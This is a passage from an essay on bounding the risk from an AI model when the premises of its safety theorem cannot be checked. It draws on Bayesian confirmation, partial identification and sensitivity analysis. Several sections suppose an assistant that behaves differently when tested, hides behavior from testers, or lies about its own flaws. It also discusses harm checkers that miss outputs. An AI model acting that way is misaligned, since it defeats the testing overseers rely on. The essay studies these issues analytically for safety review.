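The starting figures in all these calculations are suspect, because standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1. Anyone who bets against a logical truth is sure to lose. An ideal reasoner would already be certain of every logical truth, and so would learn nothing from any proof. If A entails S, then P(S|A) was 1 before anybody found the proof, and the reviewer's 70% was a mistake.

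Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, took up this difficulty to solve a problem in the history of science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by pointing out that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1, and conditioning on it could not raise the probability of the theory. Yet the argument was a good one. Garber's answer is that Einstein became more confident because he discovered a logical fact, that the theory implied the old observation.

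To account for such discoveries, Garber considers two models of learning that a hypothesis h implies some evidence e. The first requires only that P(e|h) become 1 and that the other probabilities be made consistent with this. He rejects it, partly because it allows the probability of h to rise, fall or stay the same, which is the same problem as the choice between 0.66 and 0.72. In the second, "h implies e" is a statement with its own probability, and people condition on it when they learn it. They don't have to know in advance whether it is true, as long as they respect the rule that if h is true and h implies e, then e is true. Garber proves that people can be uncertain about almost all such implications without contradicting themselves.

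In Garber's numerical example, h and the implication each have a probability of 0.4, and the probability that both are true is 0.3. Learning the implication should therefore raise the probability of h to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, but this rise comes entirely from the choice of 0.3. If h and the implication were independent, the joint probability would be 0.16 and the probability of h would stay at 0.4. The rules of probability allow any joint probability from 0 to 0.4, so the probability of h could end up anywhere from 0 to 1. Garber has shown that a rational person can learn from a proof, but how much they should learn depends on how they think the premises and the theorem are related.

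Critics doubt that this solves the problem about Mercury. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, finds internal difficulties in the approach and argues that a classical solution already existed, while *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* criticizes two recent successors as unsound or under-motivated. But a safety reviewer only needs it to be true that people can sensibly be unsure whether an implication holds before they see a proof, which is much less than a theory of scientific confirmation. Garber thinks that not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress has.

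### When a proof adds little

If confidence in the premises stays fixed, the proof raises confidence in S by

P(A) × (1 − P(S|A))

where P(S|A) is the figure from before the proof. In the example this is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percentage points. Had the reviewer already been 99% sure that true premises would make the assistant safe, the proof would have added 0.6 points. A proof also adds little if hardly anyone believes the premises. At 5% confidence in A, it adds only 1.5 points, however surprising the theorem is to mathematicians.

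This formula leaves out a second benefit, which may be larger. In *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, Eva and Hartmann (2018) examine why validity matters when an argument's premises are uncertain. They measure an argument's strength by how far evidence for its premises counts as evidence for its conclusion. By this measure, the theorem makes later work on the premises more valuable. Suppose the company studies its customers and its harm checker, and the reviewer's confidence in A rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Confidence in S would rise from 0.54 to 0.66 without the theorem, and from 0.72 to 0.93 with it. Each extra point of confidence in the premises therefore adds 0.7 points of confidence in safety, compared with 0.4 without the theorem. The company gets this benefit only if it can find evidence for the premises, and it mostly can't for an uncheckable premise like P3, that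 the system does not behave differently when tested.

### Several premises at once

A reviewer is more likely to have an opinion about each premise than about all three together. Say the reviewer is 90% confident in P1 (deployment requests resemble the tested ones), 90% in P2 (the harm checker misses nothing) and 75% in P3. Multiplying these numbers is correct only if the premises are independent, which the theorem doesn't establish. If they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.61, close to the 0.6 used so far.

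Without any assumption about dependence, one can still put limits on the answer. Marginal Revolution's *The Frechet Probability Bounds* (2015) explains the version for two events, and the general version is

1 − (sum of the doubts) ≤ P(all premises hold) ≤ P(the least likely premise)

The reviewer gives P1 and P2 a 10% chance each of being false, and P3 a 25% chance. If no two premises fail together, the chance that at least one fails is the sum, 45%, so all three hold with probability 0.55. If P1 and P2 fail only when P3 does, all three hold whenever P3 does, with probability 0.75. The reviewer's separate estimates allow any probability from 0.55 to 0.75.

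Sometimes we can tell which end of the range is more realistic. A system sophisticated enough to recognize tests may also be good at writing harmful answers that the checker misses. P2 and P3 would then tend to fail together, and the true figure would be closer to 0.75. For the Bayesian guardrail's two premises about the true theory, the figure would be closer to the other end of the range, because widening the set of theories makes one premise more likely to hold and the other less likely.

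The lower limit on the chance that all the premises hold falls quickly as premises are added. With ten premises at 95% each, that chance is between 50% and 95%, or 60% if they are independent. With twenty, the lower limit is zero, so a reader who finds every premise plausible may have almost no reason to believe that all of them hold. Combining the twenty premises into one does not help, because the same doubts remain and are harder to see.

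If the assistant has a 30% chance of being safe when some premise fails, a probability of 0.55 to 0.75 for the premises gives a probability of about 0.69 to 0.83 for S. The 30% is a crude average over the different ways a premise could fail. The assistant will probably still be safe if its new customers write slightly unusual requests, but probably not if it has been hiding its behavior from testers. A reviewer who isn't willing to guess this figure should use the lower bound of 0.55.

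### The chance that the argument is flawed

All of this takes for granted that the proof is valid and that S means what people think it means. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drop that assumption. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they point out, it has really given the probability on the condition that its argument is sound. The total probability formula then applies one level up:

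P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe|sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe|flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The reader's estimate should therefore be about a thousand times the report's, with nearly all of that probability coming from the possibility that the report is wrong.

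The report's chance of error is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and most serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill someone. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11% of statistical results, largely from rounding and copying. None of these figures measures how often safety arguments fail, and hospital dosing is very different from mathematics, but they suggest that one in a billion is far too low an error rate for any human argument.

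Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in New York State, physicists calculated that the risk of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

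The formula is hard to apply because the result depends on P(catastrophe|flawed), for which there is hardly ever any data. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues work backward from an acceptable number of deaths. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that the safety report is flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it is too bold to assume this without an argument. A physicist could reply that 0.15% is extremely high for an event that no established theory predicts. The formula can't settle who is right, but it shows that they disagree about the value of P(catastrophe|flawed).

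Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Without some mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the related objection that anyone could block any project by claiming that it has a tiny chance of doing enormous harm. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The argument also applies to itself, so even someone who is 90% sure that *Probing the Improbable* is mistaken should revise a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

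Independent arguments help, because a catastrophe then requires all of them to be flawed. The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis had three layers. First, microscopic black holes should evaporate. Second, if they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge quickly. The collider's black holes could be dangerous while natural ones are harmless only if they did shed it quickly. Third, if both claims were wrong, any black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. But adding layers can lower the probability of catastrophe only so far. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind this analysis spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. It would take twenty fully independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of a flaw, to bring the chance that all are flawed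 down to 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its calculations, its model of the particular situation and the general theory behind the model. A computer-checked proof removes errors only in the calculations. It would not have helped the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, who expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Nor would it have helped Lord Kelvin, who estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. OpenAI's testers also had a faulty model, because they had misunderstood the registry.

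How much a reviewer should worry about flaws depends on how small a risk the theorem claims. In the assistant's case, a one in a thousand chance that the proof is invalid lowers confidence in S by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is trivial beside a 25% doubt about P3. If a theorem claims that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance, the same doubt is far larger than the claimed risk, and so are much smaller doubts about the premises. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident in the premises of such a theorem, and thinks a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance if one of them fails. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000. Improving the theorem's bound to one in a trillion would barely change that risk, but evidence that raised confidence in the premises to 99.9% would cut it to about one in a million.

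## Bounds on risk when premises cannot be checked

The formulas for combining premises require a probability for each one, and a reviewer may have no good reason to give P3 75% rather than 40%. Economists have the same difficulty when they study people whose outcomes nobody recorded. One response is partial identification, developed mainly by Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University. It means working out the range of values that the data and credible assumptions allow, instead of adding assumptions until only one value is possible.

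### An average with missing data

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, starts from a simple case. Researchers draw a random sample and want the average of an outcome that lies between 0 and 1, but they observe it for only part of the sample. The average has two parts:

average = (average among the observed × share observed) + (average among the missing × share missing)

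The data reveal everything here except the average among the missing, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in these two extremes gives the worst-case bound:

observed part ≤ average ≤ observed part + share missing

The width of the range equals the share of missing data. A larger sample doesn't narrow the range, because the same share of the new data is missing. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that researchers need a better kind of data, such as data with fewer gaps.

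The range can be very wide. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses polling from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. With no assumption about the others, Trump's support was somewhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that answers are missing at random, so that people who don't respond have the same preferences as similar people who do. Many weaker assumptions are possible. For instance, if support among people who didn't respond was within ten points of support among those who did, the range is about 45% to 64%, which is still too wide to show who was ahead.

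Other assumptions work by combining ranges. In one of Manski's examples, the data on three clinicians' patients put the chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If all three groups have the same chance of survival, that chance must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, does not affect this result.

The more a researcher assumes to get these gains, the less reason others have to believe the result. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility. Probability theory supports the law whenever one assumption implies another. For example, if nonrespondents have exactly the same preferences as respondents, then their preferences are also within ten points of respondents', so the first assumption can't be more probable than the second. When neither assumption implies the other, people have to judge which is more credible.

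### Incredible certitude

Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, complains that policy analysts routinely make exact predictions from assumptions they can't support. In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, predicted that the health care legislation then before Congress would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, changed the assumptions and predicted that it would increase deficits by $562 billion, also without a range. The predictions were $700 billion apart, although both could have followed logically from their assumptions.

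Manski suggests that the office publish a low and a high figure for each bill. It already gave a range for the decade after 2019 because it considered the uncertainty by then too great for exact figures, but its estimates for the first ten years were uncertain too. People who had worked in government doubted that Congress would accept ranges. Manski tells a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, that President Johnson told an economist who offered him a range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." But the British government already asked its agencies for upper and lower estimates.

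Drug approval is closer to the assistant's case. Regulators assume that patients will respond to a drug as the trial volunteers did, which resembles P1, the premise that deployment requests resemble the tested ones. They also assume that patients who know what they are taking will respond like participants in a blinded trial, who don't know. This resembles P3, the premise that the system does not behave differently when tested. Manski calls extrapolating from such assumptions "wishful extrapolation" when nobody can defend them. A company that reported a failure rate of 0.1% without mentioning P1 would be doing the same thing.

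### A ladder of assumptions for the assistant

Suppose that 92% of deployment requests resemble the tested ones, that the assistant fails on 0.1% of these, and that nobody knows anything about the other 8%. For now, let P2 and P3 hold. The familiar requests contribute 0.92 × 0.1% = 0.092% to the overall failure rate. If the assistant never fails on an unfamiliar request, the overall rate is 0.092%. If it always does, the rate is 8.092%. The company can then add assumptions, each of which implies the one above it:

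| Assumption about the unfamiliar 8% | Overall failure rate | Harmful outputs per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.092% to 8.092% | 920 to 80,920 |
| They fail at most half the time | 0.092% to 4.092% | 920 to 40,920 |
| They fail at most 100 times as often as familiar ones | 0.092% to 0.892% | 920 to 8,920 |
| They fail at most ten times as often | 0.092% to 0.172% | 920 to 1,720 |
| They fail at least as often, and at most ten times as often | 0.1% to 0.172% | 1,000 to 1,720 |
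| They fail exactly as often | 0.1% | 1,000 |

This application to a safety theorem is an original illustration, not an established method, and the percentages are invented. The arithmetic is standard, and *Unidentified Estimands*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses it for a treatment that half the population never received. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses it to estimate how a new decision rule would perform in situations the old rule never produced, and *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) does the same for new ways of matching reviewers with papers.

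Assuming that unfamiliar requests fail at most ten times as often as familiar ones lowers the upper end from 8.092% to 0.172%, but nobody has tested those unfamiliar requests. The company could also lower the upper end without this assumption by testing more kinds of request. If only 1% of requests were unfamiliar, the upper end would be 1.099%. But it could never fall below the share of unfamiliar requests, so to show in this way that fewer than one request in a million leads to harm, the company would have to anticipate practically every request.

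Methods for testing AI systems before release often assume P1. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a procedure for certifying a system when the chance of a previously unseen kind of failure is low enough. The procedure assumes a fixed distribution of deployment inputs, so it could support the figure for the familiar 92% but not an assumption about the rest.

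**Weakening P2.** The 0.1% also depends on the premise that the harm checker misses nothing. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, consider language models that sort items into two classes, such as harmful and harmless, when nobody sees the true labels. Without outside information about the models' errors, the true share of harmful items could be anything from 0 to 100%, however many models vote. This is because the models might flag harmful and harmless items equally often, in which case their flags carry no information. Assuming that they flag harmful items *at least* as often as harmless ones doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal.

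Calibration does help. If people can establish that the checker catches at least a fraction *a* of harmful outputs, then

true failure rate ≤ flagged rate / *a*

If the checker flags 0.1% of outputs, the rate of harmful outputs is at most 0.125% if it catches at least 80% of them, and at most 0.2% if it catches at least half. The company can therefore replace the premise that the checker misses nothing with a weaker one that it might be able to support, though the checker may be better at catching harmful examples written by testers than those the assistant produces. In a toxicity-labeling example with three models, Chen and colleagues roughly halved the width of the range by using each model's measured accuracy instead of counting votes. In simulations, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) found that even loose limits on a judge's error rates made a statistical test less likely to miss a true result,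 especially with fewer than 50 human labels.

**Dropping P3.** If the assistant may behave differently when tested, every real use is missing data, and the failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related formal argument that different hypotheses about a system's alignment can predict the same behavior under evaluation and different behavior elsewhere, so even unlimited testing of the same kind cannot tell them apart. The system's behavior also affects what testers can observe, much as voters' preferences may affect whether they answer a poll. The company could assume that the assistant behaves differently on at most one request in 1,000, which would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, but no test result supports that number.

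### Deciding with a range

A range is enough for a decision if the same option is best at every value in it. Otherwise the reviewer needs a rule for choosing, and Manski discusses three.

- **Maximin** chooses the option with the least bad worst case.
- **Minimax regret** compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances. The shortfall is the option's regret, and the rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.
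- **Expected loss** puts probabilities on the values in the range and chooses the option with the lowest average loss.

Suppose an average request brings one unit of benefit, a harmful output does 100 units of harm, and withholding the assistant brings nothing. Releasing it is then worthwhile if the failure rate is below 1%. With no assumption about unfamiliar requests, a million requests could bring anything from a net benefit of 908,000 units to a net loss of 7,092,000. A reviewer using maximin would withhold the assistant, because zero is better than the worst outcome of releasing it. A reviewer using minimax regret would also withhold it, because withholding forgoes at most 908,000 units, while releasing could lose 7,092,000. A reviewer who instead estimates the failure rate on unfamiliar requests would release the assistant if the estimate were 5%, which gives an overall rate of 0.492%,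 but withhold it if the estimate were 20%, which gives 1.692%.

If a harmful output does only 20 units of harm, the possible loss shrinks to 618,400 and the possible benefit grows to 981,600. Release is then the better choice under minimax regret, but still not under maximin.

| Harm per failure | Release is worthwhile below | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected loss, with 5% failures on unfamiliar requests |
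|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 1% | Withhold | Withhold | Release |
| 20 units | 5% | Withhold | Release | Release |
| 10 units | 10% | Release | Release | Release |

If the reviewer accepts that unfamiliar requests fail at most ten times as often as familiar ones, the failure rate is at most 0.172%, and release is the better choice under all three rules in every row. People who seem to disagree about caution may instead disagree about that assumption.

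Manski thinks each of the rules is reasonable, but doesn't think any of them is the one correct rule. He also shows that when the decision-maker can treat people differently, minimizing the largest possible regret often means using a mixture. In the example with 100 units of harm, the assistant would be released to about 11% of customers, which lowers the largest possible regret from 908,000 to about 805,000. This resembles the staged releases that companies already use, which also produce data about unfamiliar requests. But the calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of customers. This might be true of rude replies, but not of instructions for making a pathogen, where one customer could be enough to cause the harm.

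All these rules also cover only the possibilities that somebody has listed. The testers in the Hugging Face incident could have applied any of them and still not considered that the package registry might send requests of its own.

### Wide ranges and disputed assumptions

The most common complaint about worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a version for surveys in 1954 but later dismissed the resulting bounds as too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero, so they don't even show whether the treatment helps or harms. Dominitz and Manski accept that one can be too cautious, and call a decision-maker who disregards credible information a "nihilist".

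The width of the bounds depends on how much is missing. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares how well language models predict 430 people's answers when given different information about those people. Some of the models' answers were missing or invalid, so the analysis assigned those answers the smallest possible error and then the largest. In 256 of 270 comparisons, the resulting range still showed which information led to better predictions. That number fell to 102 after also allowing for sampling error.

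People can also use a wide range to decide what to measure next. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, ask whether candidates with identical benchmark results can call for different decisions. If they can, no new statistic computed from those results will show which decision is right. In a toxicology dataset, they grouped compounds by their results on seven laboratory tests, and 97.9% of the groups contained both positives and negatives on an eighth test. Predicting the eighth result from the other seven gave the wrong answer for 1.19% of compounds. Running the eighth test whenever the evidence was ambiguous cut this to 0.027%, but more than 99% of compounds then needed the test. For an AI system, the equivalent of the eighth test may not exist before release.

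The objection that the ladder is itself a matter of judgment is harder to answer. The assistant's test results give no reason to choose "ten times" over five or fifty. The company could look at how often earlier versions failed on unfamiliar requests, but that would help only if the new version and its users resemble the old ones. Dominitz and Manski see the same difficulty in using past polling errors to set bounds on future ones.

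Adding different assumptions to the same data can even lead to opposite conclusions. Manski and Daniel Nagin studied whether young offenders in Utah were more likely to reoffend after residential confinement or nonresidential treatment. Without assumptions about how judges choose sentences, they could conclude little. The data suggest that confining everyone would increase reoffending if judges choose whichever sentence minimizes it, but would reduce reoffending if judges confine only the offenders they consider high-risk. Manski takes this as a reason to publish the results with and without each assumption, so that readers can see which assumption produces which conclusion.

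Reviewers can constrain the choice of layers, although publishing the layers doesn't make that choice objective. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) separate the interpretations that reviewers accept from those they consider relevant but disputed, and report results for both. They reanalyzed a benchmark that measures how often attacks on AI agents succeed. By the published calculation, attacks succeeded less often against Gemini 2.0 (20.8%) than against GPT-4o-mini (27.2%). A disputed alternative reversed the order, with 32.0% for Gemini 2.0 and 19.7% for GPT-4o-mini, but Claude 3.5 was the most resistant under every interpretation. A safety case could similarly report which conclusions hold under every ladder that a reasonable reviewer might propose. It would first need to preserve the evidence, and 110 of the 124 evaluations that Qin and Tong examined lacked the records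 needed to reconstruct a past claim.

Sometimes the data also rule out an assumption. *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* (Cooper, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) uses software that searches for every explanation consistent with both the data and the stated assumptions. For a study of bombing in Vietnam, the software found none, which refuted an assumption of a kind that researchers widely consider untestable.

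### When evidence widens the range

Some reviewers prefer to express their uncertainty as a set of probabilities, because they don't know enough to justify a single number. These sets, known as imprecise probabilities, have an odd property called dilation, which means that evidence can widen the range whichever way it turns out.

Suppose one in ten assistants of a certain type has a particular flaw, so a reviewer gives the flaw a probability of exactly 10%. Engineers then ask the assistant whether it has the flaw. It answers such questions either always truthfully or always falsely, regardless of whether it has the flaw, and the reviewer has no idea how likely it is to be the truthful kind. If that probability is *t*, Bayes' rule gives

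P(flaw | "yes") = 0.1*t* / (0.1*t* + 0.9(1 − *t*))

This is 0 when *t* is 0 and 1 when *t* is 1. Since *t* could be anything from 0 to 1, so could the probability of the flaw. The same is true if the answer is "no", so either answer from the assistant widens the reviewer's estimate from exactly 10% to a range of 0 to 100%. A reviewer who uses maximin, and who can accept a 10% chance of the flaw but not a 100% chance, would release the assistant without asking but withhold it after either answer, and so would rather not ask.

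Critics of imprecise probabilities see this as a reason to use a single number. With *t* at one half, either answer leaves the probability of the flaw at 10%. Defenders reply that using one half means claiming to know that truthful and untruthful assistants are equally common, and that it is reasonable to become less certain after getting evidence one can't interpret. The reviewer can also choose a policy before asking, since for any given *t* the probabilities after the two possible answers still average to 10%.

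Dilation doesn't affect the ladder, because adding an assumption to a fixed body of data can only narrow the range or leave it unchanged. Dilation arises when people update on evidence of unknown reliability, such as a clean test result for a reviewer who has no view about P3. The remedy is to learn how reliable the evidence is. If experiments on assistants with known flaws showed that *t* is at least 90%, a "no" would lower the probability of the flaw to 1.2% or less, and a "yes" would raise it to at least 50%.

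## How badly a premise can fail before the conclusion does

The ladder of assumptions led from premises to a range of failure rates, but a reviewer can also start from the conclusion that matters, such as "at most 1% of requests lead to harm", and ask how false a premise can be before the conclusion no longer follows. The smallest violation of the premise that has this effect is its breakdown point. Finding it is part of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a conclusion changes as a premise gets further from the truth. Statisticians developed many of the tools to study medical questions that nobody could settle with an experiment.

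### A hidden cause of smoking and cancer

In the 1950s, researchers found that smokers got lung cancer far more often than nonsmokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher objected that the same genes might make people want to smoke and also make them prone to cancer, in which case smoking itself could be harmless. Researchers could not randomly assign people to smoke for decades, so they could not check the premise that the two groups had no such hidden difference.

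Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 by asking how large the hidden difference would have to be. Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, credit them with settling the question and helping to start the field. Suppose smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as nonsmokers, but only because of a gene. If nobody without the gene gets cancer, the gene must be nine times as common among smokers. If some people without it also get cancer, their cases narrow the gap between the groups, so the gene must be more than nine times as common among smokers. It must also raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold. Smokers and nonsmokers could still differ in many hidden ways, but Fisher's theory would need a difference at least this large.

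Paul Rosenbaum's gamma (Γ) measures a similar violation. It limits how far the odds of treatment can differ between two people with the same recorded characteristics, as *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains. If Γ is 1, they have the same odds, as in a randomized experiment. If Γ is 2, one person's odds may be up to twice the other's, so if the treatment is smoking and exactly one of them smokes, each person's chance of being the smoker is between 1/3 and 2/3. For any Γ, that chance is at most Γ/(1 + Γ).

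Suppose researchers have ten such pairs, exactly one person in each pair has cancer, and it is the smoker every time. If smoking is harmless, the chance of this result is at most

(Γ / (1 + Γ))¹⁰

This is 0.1% when Γ is 1, 1.7% when Γ is 2 and 5.6% when Γ is 3. By the usual 5% standard, the evidence that smoking matters is no longer significant once Γ reaches about 2.9.

Γ restricts only the link between the hidden cause and smoking. A newer measure, the E-value, takes account of the link with the disease too. Suppose a hidden cause is *a* times as common among treated people and multiplies the risk of the outcome by *b*. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that it can inflate the risk ratio (the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other) by at most a factor of

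*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

They also proved that no smaller bound would be correct, because one can always construct a hidden cause that reaches this one. If *a* and *b* are equal, the factor is as large as the observed risk ratio RR when both equal

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 3.41. A hidden cause could account for the whole association if its risk ratios with the treatment and the outcome were both 3.41. If one were lower, the other would have to be higher.

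VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, apply this to a study in which formula-fed infants died of respiratory infections 3.9 times as often as breastfed ones. The researchers had adjusted for income and education but not for smoking. If smoking was twice as common among mothers who didn't breastfeed and made such deaths up to four times as likely, smoking could inflate the ratio by a factor of at most 1.6, leaving a ratio of at least 2.4. The E-value is about 7.3, or 3.0 using the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

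A result can be statistically convincing and still have a low breakdown point. In another of their examples, breastfed children had 0.8 times the risk of leukemia. The p-value was below 0.001, so chance was an unlikely explanation, but the E-value was only 1.8. For breastfeeding and the mother's risk of ovarian cancer, the evidence against chance was weaker, with a p-value of 0.006, but the E-value was higher, at 3.4. A larger sample reduces the role of chance but doesn't rule out a hidden cause. Similarly, testing more requests of the same kind adds no support for P1, the premise that deployment requests resemble the tested ones.

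### Benchmarks from measured causes

Whether an E-value of 7.3 is large depends on how strong hidden causes tend to be. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, suggest comparing hidden causes with ones researchers have measured. Their example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people who had been injured in attacks on their villages were more willing to make peace than their neighbors. Within a village, bombs fell more or less indiscriminately, so injury was close to random, although militias targeted women. But perhaps people near the village center were injured more often and also had different politics.

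Cinelli and Hazlett calculate a "robustness value" of 13.9%. If hidden causes explain less than 13.9% of the remaining variation both in who was injured and in attitudes to peace, they can't account for the whole effect. A hidden cause as strong as gender would explain about 1% of the remaining variation in injury and 12% of that in attitudes. Even a cause three times as strong would leave about a third of the estimated effect, although chance could then explain what was left.

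The result looks much less secure when the benchmark is the person's village. In their tutorial on the *sensemakr* software, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett show that a hidden cause only a fifth as strong as village would reverse it. They consider such a cause unlikely, because villages differed greatly in how heavily they were attacked and the analysis already adjusts for village. This is a judgment about the war in Darfur that no statistic could replace.

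Benchmarking can also mislead people whose judgment is right. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect, along with a measured cause and a hidden cause of equal strength. The uncorrected estimate of the treatment's effect was 0.5. A researcher who correctly assumed that the two causes were equally strong, and used the measured cause's apparent strength as the benchmark, would have concluded that the true effect was at least 0.31. This bound was wrong because leaving out the hidden cause had distorted the estimate of the measured cause's strength. With the proper correction, the bound fell to 0.

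### Breakdown points for the assistant

Suppose the assistant's theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most 0.1% on test requests, and the reviewer will tolerate 1% in deployment. P1 is certainly not exactly true, so the reviewer needs to know how much deployment requests can differ from test requests before the failure rate could exceed 1%.

One way to measure the difference is to say that no kind of request is more than γ times as common in deployment as in testing. (This γ is a ratio of frequencies, whereas Rosenbaum's is a ratio of odds.) Each kind of request then produces at most γ times its former share of failures, so

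failure rate in deployment ≤ γ × 0.1%

The bound reaches 1% when γ is 10, which is the breakdown point.

Another measure is total variation, δ. This is the largest difference, over all possible groups of requests, between the group's share of deployment requests and its share of test requests. The requests on which the assistant fails form one such group, so their share can grow by at most δ:

failure rate in deployment ≤ 0.1% + δ

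By this measure, the breakdown point is 0.9 percentage points.

The two measures can give opposite verdicts on the same change:

| Change from testing to deployment | γ | Bound using γ | δ | Bound using δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of request grows from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.01 points | 0.11% |
| One kind grows from 50% of requests to 75% | 1.5 | 0.15% | 25 points | 25.1% |
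| A kind that never appeared in testing makes up 8% | Unlimited | 100% | 8 points | 8.1% |

Both bounds are valid in every row, so the reviewer can use the smaller one. The first two changes are then tolerable, but the third is not. If a company reported only γ, the first change would look disastrous, and if it reported only δ, the second would.

The choice of measure also affects how much a better theorem would help. If mathematicians tightened the guarantee from 0.1% to 0.01%, the breakdown point would rise from 10 to 100 for γ, but only from 0.9 to 0.99 percentage points for δ. A tighter theorem would therefore help a company whose customers will make familiar requests in new proportions, but would barely help one that expects new kinds of request.

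Medical researchers face the same choice. Ding and VanderWeele's 2014 paper discusses whether bad temper, which was more common among smokers, could explain why smokers died more often of coronary artery disease. Bad temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers, and their death rate was only 1.7 times as high, so applying Cornfield's condition to the ratios did not rule out bad temper. Comparing differences did, because the gap in bad temper was 0.012 percentage points and the gap in deaths was 0.013. That margin was only 0.001, however, and another study put the gap in deaths at 0.012, the same as the gap in bad temper. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that researchers can define the relative importance of hidden and measured causes in many ways, each leading to a different robustness check, and proposes axioms for narrowing the choice.

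### Several premises failing at once

A breakdown point for one premise assumes that the others hold. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, relax two premises together. They plot the size of one violation against the size of the other and draw the curve, called the breakdown frontier, beyond which the conclusion no longer follows. The area under the curve measures how robust the conclusion is.

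The study applied the method to data on child soldiering and wages in northern Uganda. The first premise was that, in effect, chance decided who became a soldier. The second was that becoming a soldier would not change the order in which people ranked by wage. Sufficiently weak conclusions survived moderate failures of both premises. Some stronger conclusions could survive a failure of the second premise but not necessarily of the first.

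For the assistant, suppose the harm checker flags 0.1% of test outputs but catches only a fraction *a* of the harmful ones, which violates P2. The rate of harm in testing could then be as high as 0.1% / *a*, and the rate in deployment could be γ times that. To stay within 1%, the company needs

γ ≤ 10 × *a*

This is a breakdown frontier. γ can be at most 10 if the checker catches every harmful output, 8 if it catches 80% of them, and 5 if it catches half. If it catches only 10%, there is no room for any change in the requests.

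P3, the premise that the assistant does not behave differently when tested, adds a third dimension. Suppose the assistant behaves differently on a share *s* of real requests and might fail on all of them. The condition becomes

γ × 0.1% / *a* + *s* ≤ 1%

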